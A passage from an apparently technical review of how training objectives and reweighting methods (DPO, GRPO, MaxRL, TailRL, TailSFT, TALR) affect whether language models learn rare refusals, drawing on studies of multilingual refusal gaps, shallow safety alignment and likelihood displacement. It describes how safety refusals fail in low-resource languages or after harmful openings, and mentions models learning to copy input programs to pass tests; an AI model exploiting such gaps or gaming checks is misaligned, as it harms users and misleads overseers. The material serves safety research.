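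If training recalculated the probability weights from the current model, they would probably not stop this drift, because the weight on a compliant answer would rise as compliance became more likely. Weights computed from a frozen copy of the original model, as in *PriFT*, would keep favoring both the original model's refusals and its mistakes.

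## What has safety training shown about refusals in unusual situations?

No published experiment appears to have compared refusals trained with NLL to refusals trained with a probability-weighted loss in rare contexts. None appears to have made this comparison for refusals trained by rejection sampling either.

A few studies come close to testing whether likelihood weighting neglects rare refusals. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher and gives more weight to tokens that matter for safety. The weight depends partly on how certain the teacher is about the next token. This differs from weighting by the student's own probability, because the teacher can be certain of a refusal that the student would rarely give. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) trains refusals with NLL and with reinforcement learning, but it studies over-refusal.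 Nguyen and colleagues use likelihood weights that protect refusals the model already has.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of safety-trained models in uncommon conditions and from comparisons of other training objectives.

### Refusals in less common languages

Language is a convenient way to test refusals in unusual situations because researchers can make the same request in a common language and a rare one. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. Developers seldom publish how much text they trained on in each language, so the researchers sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

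| Languages | Share of Common Crawl | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource, such as English and Chinese | Above 1% | 87.9 |
| 7 medium-resource, such as Arabic and Hindi | 0.1–1% | 78.9 |
| 6 low-resource, such as Swahili and Yoruba | Below 0.1% | 43.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6 percent in the first group to 28.8 percent in the last, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 94.5 to 70.3 percent. The models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

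A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without helping with it. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, as well as 50 harmless requests in Somali. For the harmful requests, he separately counted unclear answers, which were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

| Model | English: refused (%) | Somali: refused (%) | Somali: complied (%) | Somali: unclear (%) | Harmless Somali requests: helpful answers (%) |
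|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |

Aya refused far fewer requests in Somali than in English, but it also complied with fewer: 4 percent, compared with 17 percent in English. Most of the drop in refusals came from models that could barely write a useful answer to anything in Somali.

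Weak language ability can also make a model look safe. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found that Qwen2.5-7B "refused" all 500 harmful requests in Hausa before any Hausa training. Their judge's only safety ratings were safe and unsafe, and it rated the language of 96.2 percent of these refusals as low quality. In Dahir's test, the same model refused 25 percent of Somali requests. The two studies used different languages and prompts, but much of the gap in refusal rates probably comes from how each scored unclear answers.

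Measuring only refusals of harmful requests can also miss over-refusal. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 corrected Hausa examples, the model still refused every harmful request, but its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 9.6 to 40.5 percent.

Larger and newer models show much smaller gaps. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. On average, 24.5 percent of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2 percent in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 17.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested prompts with parts in different languages, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4 to 99.5 percent of them in each of nine configurations.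 *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that depends on the type of harm.

Models sometimes give less harmful answers in another language than in English. In the main *ROK-FORTRESS* experiment, the average harm score of 14 models was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. The Korean answers were about half as long, which may have lowered their scores, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers simply classified answers as harmful or not.

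### What the language gaps can and cannot show

Lower refusal rates in low-resource languages are consistent with neglect by a likelihood-weighted objective, because these languages are rare contexts and a refusal in them may also be a rare response. But a model trained with plain NLL could show the same gap if its safety data contained few examples in those languages, or if it had learned too little of them in pretraining to understand the request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* notes that separating the effects of pretraining and safety training would require information about the training data in each language and experiments that vary the two stages independently.

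The refusal rates also don't measure how probable a refusal was, which matters most for likelihood weighting. Aziz and colleagues, like Dahir, took the most probable token at each step, so a refusal with a probability of 0.4 and one with a probability of 0.0001 could both count as missing. In the one-logit model from earlier sections, probability weighting takes about twice as long as NLL to raise the first probability to 0.5 and nearly 1,000 times as long to raise the second.

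In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) changed the mix of training languages while keeping the objective fixed. They started with two Llama models that other developers had altered to stop refusing, and retrained them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one. Each pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

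| Training data | Number of pairs | 8B model (%) | 70B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.99 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29 | 9.06 |
| 12 European languages | 34,668 | 5.98 | 0.77 |

Training on English pairs alone removed most of the failures in six languages that were absent from the training data. For the larger model, with 70B parameters, adding the other languages removed most of the rest. In Slovenian, for example, the failure rate fell from 19.80 to 1.47 percent. The smaller model did slightly worse with the multilingual data. The multilingual set was twelve times as large, so the larger model may have benefited from the extra examples as well as from the languages. Changing the data changed the gap even though the objective stayed the same, so a gap alone is weak evidence about the objective. Transfer to Somali or Yoruba could be much weaker, because the web contains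 far less text in them than in these European languages.

To find the cause, Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones in the high-resource languages, and used the difference between the averages to give each new request a harmfulness score. In most languages, including low-resource ones, the score separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower, so they were less likely to reach the range associated with refusal.

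The researchers then built a classifier on these activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and used it to steer the model toward or away from refusing. In the low-resource languages, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 points, with no change to the model's weights. This suggests that the models had already learned much of what they needed and a modest number of examples might be enough to connect it to refusal. The result doesn't explain why the scores were low before steering.

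### Refusals late in an answer

A rare context can also arise partway through an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions along the text of harmful answers. Safety training had mainly changed the models' next-token probabilities over the first few tokens, and had changed them much less after that.

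A model that starts its answer with a refusal usually goes on to refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the same requests. That fell to 16.4 percent when researchers made its answers start with "I cannot", because the model had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

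Safety training concentrates on the opening of a refusal partly because NLL has its largest gradients on improbable tokens, and a new refusal is improbable mainly in its first words. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if the pretrained model already continues refusals consistently, the tokens after an early cutoff can contribute only a limited amount to the SFT gradient. The same holds for DPO at the start of training.

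Small gradients on the later words of a refusal aren't a problem, because the model can already write them. The model is weak late in a harmful answer, where it should stop and refuse but has had almost no practice doing so. Qi and colleagues give two reasons for this lack of practice. People who write demonstrations don't naturally begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful beginning, so training can't penalize what it does next.

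Suppose an assistant's answer to a dangerous request begins harmfully once in 1,000 samples. If the assistant always continues, one answer in 1,000 is harmful. If it recovers 99 percent of the time, the rate falls to one in 100,000. But if training samples rollouts in groups of eight, only about one group in 125 would contain a harmful beginning from which the assistant could learn to recover. Poor recovery could therefore contribute to the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found by sampling the same requests thousands of times. Reweighting the tokens of ordinary refusals would not directly help, because those refusals never begin harmfully.

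Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 by around the twentieth token.

They attribute the decline to gradients that weaken at later positions. To find undertrained positions, they count "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 such tokens at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

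The count is hard to interpret as a measure of incomplete training. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models differ, each must assign some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count was also highest at the early positions, where training had changed the model most, and the most frequent base-favored tokens were mainly punctuation and formatting. Bach and colleagues also used models from different releases for this analysis, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

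A separate experiment gives better evidence that later positions matter. When Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens favored by the base model throughout generation, the share of harmful beginnings that led to a harmful answer fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Most measures of general ability changed by no more than about two points, though the score on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The experiment shows that the later part of an answer can be made much safer, but it doesn't establish which feature of the original training left it weak.

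### How preference training can weaken refusals

DPO can also reduce refusals when its only purpose is to teach them. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] ),

where π_ref is the model before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Both can become less probable as long as the rejected answer falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

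"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on unsafe requests, with pairs of answers that each model had generated itself. If only one answer in a pair was a refusal, it was labeled as the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training.

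The preference pairs caused this. The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs. A model computes each token's logit by comparing an internal vector for the context with a vector for that token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If both tokens express refusal, the part their vectors share cancels out, and what remains may point toward something unrelated to refusing.

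For example, suppose each answer is a single token whose vector has two numbers, one for refusing and one for style. The preferred refusal is (1, 0.2), the rejected refusal is (1, −0.8), and a compliant answer is (−1, 1). The difference between the two refusals is (0, 1), so training changes only the style component of the context vector. If that component increases by two, the probabilities change as follows.

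| Answer | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | +0.4 | 60% | 53% |
| Rejected refusal | −1.6 | 30% | 4% |
| Compliance | +2.0 | 10% | 44% |

DPO has lowered its loss by making the preferred refusal about 15 times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely. But the model's overall chance of refusing has dropped from 90 to 56 percent. Razin and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in real models trained on a single prompt. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more probable.

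This problem differs from likelihood weighting. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, whether the preferred refusal has a probability of 0.9 or 0.01. DPO also reduced refusals that were already common, whereas likelihood weighting mainly slows the learning of improbable ones. The remedies differ too. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5 percent of pairs whose answers differed most in the model's internal representations, the refusal rate no longer fell. Adding an NLL term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs increased refusals more.

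Later results partly fit this account. Krasnodębska and colleagues paired refusals with harmful answers, which are clearly distinct, and DPO restored refusals in both of their models. Lemofouet and colleagues added 7,000 Hausa pairs in which both answers were safe, and found almost no benefit from them under DPO. The refusal rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, so they couldn't use it to detect displacement. But the language quality of the refusals, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.35 after SFT to 0.04 after DPO. Fluent refusals may have lost probability to clumsy ones, but the researchers didn't measure those probabilities. Quality fell just as sharply when they used only the 3,000 corrected pairs, so similarity between the paired answers can't be the whole explanation.

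### Six objectives compared

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared training objectives more broadly. They fine-tuned models on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tested them with harmful requests disguised in five ways. The next table describes the objectives and gives the average share of these requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after it was fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics.

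| Objective | Method | Safety information in training | Successful harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | NLL | None | 8.5 |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Unsafe answers as rejected examples | 9.1 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | NLL with a marker before the prompt | Markers for safe and unsafe behavior | 9.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | NLL with altered prompts | Explicit requests for bad behavior in some prompts | 10.1 |
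| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | NLL plus a preference term | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | 6.8 |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | NLL plus a penalty for drifting from the original model | None | 11.5 |

With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives differed little in safety. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they differed more, and harmful requests succeeded most often after SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, 8.7 percent of harmful requests succeeded on the model trained with ORPO, which solved 60.0 percent of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3 percent and 73.5 percent.

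The table's averages across all budgets don't match this ranking. SFT has the second-lowest rate, and KL-regularized fine-tuning has the highest, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as limiting the growth of vulnerability. On the other three tasks, every objective averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with overlapping margins of error. The advantage of particular objectives therefore seems to depend on both the task and the amount of training.

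The methods were trained on different safety data, which makes the cause harder to identify. ORPO's data included pairs of safe and unsafe answers, while SFT's included neither, so the data may partly explain ORPO's lower rate. It can't be the full explanation, because DPO's data also included unsafe answers and DPO did no better than SFT. ORPO's combination of an NLL term with preference pairs may also matter, as it did in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

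None of the six objectives weights a token by its own probability. Four use NLL on the target answers, three of them with a changed prompt or an added penalty, and the other two use preference pairs. The experiment also measured how well models kept refusing while they learned something else. Adding a probability-weighted objective to the same design therefore would not show how quickly a model learns a refusal that it rarely gives.

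## Which changes to the weights help a model learn rare correct behavior?

If training gives too little weight to a refusal that the model rarely produces, an obvious remedy is to increase that weight. Reinforcement learning can add weight to prompts with low pass rates, to unlikely answers or to unusually high rewards. Fine-tuning can shift weight between examples or between tokens. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly on mathematics and programming. None of the main experiments described below measured refusals or other safety behaviors, so we can only infer how the methods would affect the assistant in the running example.

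### Dividing by the number of successes

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the successful answers to a prompt and divides by the number of answers sampled. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, which divides by the number of successes instead. A lone success among eight answers counts eight times as much as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. The only change in code is to the advantage, which MaxRL computes by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

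The method comes from an identity for the pass rate p:

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k samples all fail, raising log p means raising pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, each with weight 1/k. Expected reward keeps only the pass@1 term. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, which gives each prompt the weight

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p.

T is the number of rollouts, or one less in the version that subtracts the average. At a pass rate of 0.001, the weight is about 16 for T = 16 and 632 for T = 1,000. Exact log-likelihood would give a weight of 1,000, while GRPO with 16 rollouts can't exceed 3.9. In the one-logit model with groups of eight, MaxRL takes about 150 units of time to raise a pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5, while GRPO takes about 390.

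If no sampled answer succeeds, MaxRL makes no update. With a pass rate of 0.001 and 16 rollouts, this happens 98.4 percent of the time. The weight of 16 is therefore an average over many groups with no update and a few with very large updates.

The gains over GRPO were clearest where training data were plentiful. On a task with a million mazes, a small model trained with MaxRL on 16 rollouts per maze beat one trained with GRPO on 128. On grade-school mathematics, where a 360-million-parameter model went through the same problems up to 50 times, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL started more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30. The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers,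 the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to match their performance.

With MaxRL, the model also produced at least one correct answer for a larger share of the training prompts, so it could learn from more of them. MaxRL's weight applies to whole prompts, so it is better suited to prompts where refusing is the only acceptable response, like the unusual request in the running example, than to prompts where a common acceptable answer competes with a rare one.

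### Reducing the weight of easy prompts

Plyusov and colleagues leave hard prompts almost alone and weaken the updates from easy ones. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the share of the group's answers that succeeded. They chose γ = 0.5 in seven of nine settings and γ = 1 in the other two. In large groups, γ = 0.5 turns GRPO's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) into 1/√p, which removes the extra weight that GRPO puts on prompts the model nearly always gets right.

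The table shows the advantage of each success and each failure in a group of eight.

| Successes in the group | GRPO: success / failure | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5: success / failure | MaxRL: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 2.47 / −0.35 | 7 / −1 |
| 4 | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.13 / −0.94 | 0.14 / −1 |

The bottom row shows a rare failure, with one harmful answer among seven good ones. GRPO gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.65, while F-GRPO and MaxRL give it about −1. F-GRPO and MaxRL speed up the learning of rare successes, at least relative to other prompts, but they penalize rare failures less than GRPO does.

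Plyusov and colleagues added the factor to GRPO and to DAPO and CISPO, the two variants with looser clipping. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with eight rollouts per prompt, without and with the factor:

| Method | Mathematics, pass@1 (%) | Mathematics, pass@256 (%) | Other tasks, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 → 38.6 | 64.1 → 70.3 | 55.9 → 63.3 |
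| DAPO | 39.4 → 40.5 | 69.3 → 72.5 | 58.4 → 63.6 |
| CISPO | 39.5 → 39.5 | 73.2 → 76.8 | 59.0 → 65.9 |

With GRPO, the factor mostly restored performance lost during training, since the untrained model already scored 70.5 percent. On tasks outside the training data, all three methods scored below the untrained model even with the factor. Correct solutions that were rare before training still became less likely, with their NLL rising by 0.46, compared with 0.68 under plain GRPO.

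Part of the gain on mathematics came from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate by a matching amount, pass@256 rose to 69.2 percent without reweighting. A penalty for drifting from the starting model raised it to 72.0 percent, more than F-GRPO did. But on the other tasks, the lower learning rate reached only 57.9 percent and the penalty 60.0 percent, so the factor helped there.

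A maze experiment comes closer to the running example, because the checker accepted only one path through each maze. Depending on group size, F-GRPO solved 74.4 to 93.6 percent of mazes on the first try, while GRPO solved 65.6 to 75.8 percent. The factor can therefore help even when a prompt has no other correct answers to preserve.

### Paying more for unlikely answers

To change how credit is divided within a prompt, He and colleagues introduced the unlikeliness reward. It ranks the G answers in a group by their probability under the current model, from 0 for the most likely to G − 1 for the least likely, and gives each correct answer the reward

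1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G.

The unlikeliness reward gives a correct answer 0.75 if it is the most likely in its group and almost 1 if it is the least likely. Incorrect answers get 0. Suppose that only the most and least likely answers in a group of eight are correct. GRPO alone would give each an advantage of 1.73, but adding the unlikeliness reward changes this to 1.42 for the most likely answer and 2.00 for the least likely.

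On He and colleagues' theorem-proving task, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 training theorems. Adding the unlikeliness reward raised this to 8,023, and combining the reward with two passes over each batch raised it to 8,065. Two passes without the reward reached 8,008, so the reward's own contribution is hard to separate from that of other changes, which included a stronger drift penalty. The reward takes less time than extra passes, though, each of which adds about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise takes about 190.

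The clearest evidence for the reward is its effect on the least likely correct proofs. GRPO had almost never raised their probability, but the combined version did so more often than it raised the probability of likely proofs. On held-out theorems, the reward improved results when the model had many attempts and slightly worsened them when it had one or two. Plyusov and colleagues later found a similar trade-off on ordinary mathematics problems with groups of eight. Pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 69.1 percent, while pass@1 barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.1 percent.

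For the unusual request, the reward would have no effect at first. When a group contains only one refusal, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the size of that refusal's reward, so its advantage stays at 2.65. The reward starts to have an effect once a group contains several refusals with different wording.

It could also shift a model that already refuses reliably away from its standard refusal and toward more unusual ones. He and colleagues write that correctness still determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, but that isn't true when nearly every answer is correct. If 31 of 32 answers are refusals and the least likely answer complies, the average reward is 0.84. The most likely refusal earns only 0.75, so training makes it less likely, though the compliant answer still gets the largest push down.

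### Rewards that are not just right or wrong

MaxRL needs a yes-or-no score. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded scores by treating every score between 0 and 1 as a threshold that an answer either exceeds or misses. The method, TailRL, maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. In practice, it splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the sampled answers that exceed it, then subtracts the group's average credit. With yes-or-no scores, TailRL is the same as MaxRL.

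Suppose a judge scores a clear refusal 1, a vague evasion 0.5 and a compliant answer 0. A group contains one clear refusal, four evasions and three compliant answers. Five answers exceed the thresholds below 0.5, so each earns 0.1 from those thresholds. Only the clear refusal exceeds the thresholds above 0.5, so it earns another 0.5.

| Answer | Score | Advantage under expected reward | TailRL credit | TailRL advantage |
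|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 1 | +0.625 | 0.6 | +0.475 |
| Evasion | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| Compliance | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |

Training on expected reward reinforces evasion because evasion scores above average. TailRL very slightly discourages evasion in this group, which leaves more probability for the clear refusal.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on locating objects in images, finding paths through mazes, clicking on parts of a screen and speeding up computer programs. In the mazes, they used starting models that found a shortest path in anywhere from about 1 percent to 0.01 percent of tries. With groups of 16 rollouts, TailRL learned reliably from the weakest starting models, but GRPO did not. At a rate of 0.01 percent, only about one group in 600 contains a shortest path, so partial credit for getting closer to the goal must have supplied much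 of the early signal.

The programming task shows why the TailRL objective could be dangerous for an assistant. The reward was equal to the program's speedup if the program was correct, and zero otherwise. Models trained with GRPO learned to copy the input program, which is correct but no faster, and passed every test more than 98 percent of the time. Models trained with TailRL kept trying risky rewrites. The best of their 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, but a single attempt was less likely to be correct than with GRPO. That is a good trade when software can test the attempts and discard the failures, but a user of a chat assistant normally sees only one answer. For safety, the worst answers matter most, so risk-averse methods give more weight to the worst outcomes rather than the best.

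### Dropping examples the model has already learned

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) stops training on supervised examples that have already improved. Before fine-tuning, it records the loss of every example under the starting model. At each step, it compares the current losses in the batch with the recorded ones, drops the fraction of examples whose loss has fallen most, and applies ordinary NLL to the rest. A dropped example can return later if other examples have improved more than it has.

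The method was tested by fine-tuning OLMo-3 7B on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets, which gave 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. Pass@16 was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of them. The largest gain, from 24.2 to 41.0 percent, came on a test of predicting a program's output. The largest loss was 2.7 points, on writing short Python functions. Changes in pass@1 were mixed.

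The broader range of answers helped in later reinforcement learning. Malladi and colleagues ran GRPO with four rollouts per prompt from both kinds of checkpoint, and the TailSFT model finished with the higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one comparison, on Python problems, it scored lower than the other model before GRPO (51.4 percent against 53.0) but higher afterward (73.5 against 69.6).

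The TailSFT paper also offers a test for when to use the method. The test compares how much ordinary fine-tuning lowers pass@16 on some problems with how much it raises it on others. In all 11 settings where the losses were larger, TailSFT helped or made almost no difference. The test counts only problems that the starting model sometimes solves, so it leaves out those the model practically never solves.

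Whether TailSFT would help with a rare refusal depends on whether reinforcement learning follows it. In the simplified version that Malladi and colleagues analyze, training on an answer stops once its probability has grown by a fixed factor. With a factor of 20, training on a refusal that starts at a probability of 0.01 would stop at 0.2, and without a later stage the assistant would still comply four times in five. But a group of eight rollouts would then contain at least one refusal 83 percent of the time, up from 8 percent, which would give reinforcement learning more refusals to reward.

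### Minimum weights for improbable tokens

A simple repair for probability-weighted losses is to keep the weight from falling below some floor. Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), from Lin and colleagues, does this. As *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements it, a target token of probability p has the weight

max(p^(1/τ), 0.01),

where τ is the median, over the batch, of each example's average loss.

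When τ = 1, this is DFT with a floor. A token that starts at a probability of 0.0001 takes about 570 units of time to reach 0.5 in the one-logit model, compared with about 10,000 under DFT and 10 under NLL. But the first word of the unusual refusal starts at 0.01, where DFT's weight is already 0.01, so the floor doesn't help it.

A smaller τ makes the refusal slower to learn. If the typical token has a probability of about 0.74, τ is about 0.3, and every token below 0.25 gets only the minimum weight. The refusal then takes about 440 units to learn, four times as long as under DFT. The minimum weight would have to be much higher to help with a behavior like this one.

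*PriFT* and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) both compare TALR with DFT and with unweighted fine-tuning. In the last row of the table, unweighted fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Test | Unweighted (%) | DFT (%) | TALR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy | 23.54 | 35.89 | 36.70 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 | 55.52 | 53.86 | 58.06 |
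| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy | 23.22 | 36.36 | 35.07 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 | 55.03 | 57.41 | 59.18 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43.86 | 42.19 | 43.73 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.72 | 40.04 | 40.72 |

Both mathematics models found more solutions in 16 attempts after fine-tuning with TALR than with DFT, but fewer than before fine-tuning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the floor, because TALR also changes the shape of the weight above the floor.

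*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) goes further and gives improbable tokens extra weight. It computes each token's loss under the frozen starting model and sets the weight to

(1 − α) + α × (token's loss ÷ average loss in the answer).

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and the floor is 1 − α. In the earlier example of a 30-token refusal, the first token has probability 0.01 and the others 0.9 each. With α = 0.5, the first token gets a weight of about 9.5 and each of the others about 0.7. The first token then contributes about 82 percent of the initial gradient on the target logits, compared with 25 percent under NLL and 0.4 percent under DFT. The method uses these weights to train a teacher model for a specialist field, where the tokens that the starting model gets wrong often contain facts it hasn't learned.

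### Why weights can fade

The effect of such weights may fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early on, but their effect had almost disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 percent of the time. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases.

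One explanation for why example weights lose influence during training comes from earlier theory. A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to misclassify one to get another right. Further training mainly increases its confidence, and in simple linear models the boundary between the classes settles where it is farthest from the nearest examples, whatever their weights. In experiments, penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' influence. So did batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, but not dropout, which switches off random units during training.

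*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this fading and of how weights affect performance on new data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also lists importance tempering, an alternative designed for networks large enough to fit all their data.

Language models usually make only a few passes over their fine-tuning data, so the early period when the weights matter may be most of training. The effect of the weights also fades only if the model can fit every example. If the data contain both refusals and compliant answers for what the model treats as the same context, the model can't fit them all however long it trains, and the weights keep affecting the outcome.

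### Mistakes and noise

Giving more weight to improbable tokens also gives more weight to errors in the data. A mislabeled token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 9.5, the same as the first word of a correct refusal. TailSFT has a related weakness. An example that contradicts the rest of the data is hard to learn, so its loss falls little and TailSFT keeps it in training.

In reinforcement learning, the errors come from the checker, and they matter most where pass rates are low. Suppose the assistant refuses a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, and the checker accepts 90 percent of refusals but also 1 percent of compliant answers. About 11 of every 12 accepted answers are then harmful. Training still favors refusals on average, because a refusal is 90 times as likely to be accepted as a compliant answer. But most of the updates that MaxRL enlarges would reinforce a harmful answer,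 and if the answers accepted by mistake all share some feature, the model could learn to produce that feature more often.

Large weights also make training noisier. With 16 rollouts, MaxRL makes the update from a lone success 16 times as large as ordinary reinforcement learning does, which multiplies its variance by 256. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives log-likelihood, and larger values favor hard prompts even more. The analysis shows that the best γ is not always 1 and depends on the measure of success, how easily each prompt's pass rate can change, and the noise. Much of an update can go to a prompt that barely responds to training. Zheng did not test this mathematical argument by training a language model. For supervised training, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weighting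 particular tokens too aggressively can collapse the model's distribution and leave later reinforcement learning little to explore.

No finite weight helps with a correct answer that never appears in the samples. MaxRL, F-GRPO and the unlikeliness reward would have no correct answer to upweight. TailRL could still learn if some of the failed answers scored better than others. TailSFT and the token weights avoid the problem only because their training data already contains the correct answer.

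## When does changing the data work better than changing the weights?

If the assistant never samples a refusal of the unusual request, or if the request never appears among the prompts, changing the weights can't help, but new data can supply the missing refusal or prompt.

Changing the data works better than changing the weights when the added examples differ from one another. Under NLL, ten copies of a refusal have the same average gradient as one copy with a weight of ten, so duplicating an example does no more than raising its weight. A large weight on a single successful answer pulls the model toward everything in that answer, including its incidental wording, while forty different successful answers mainly reinforce what they have in common.

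### More attempts at hard prompts

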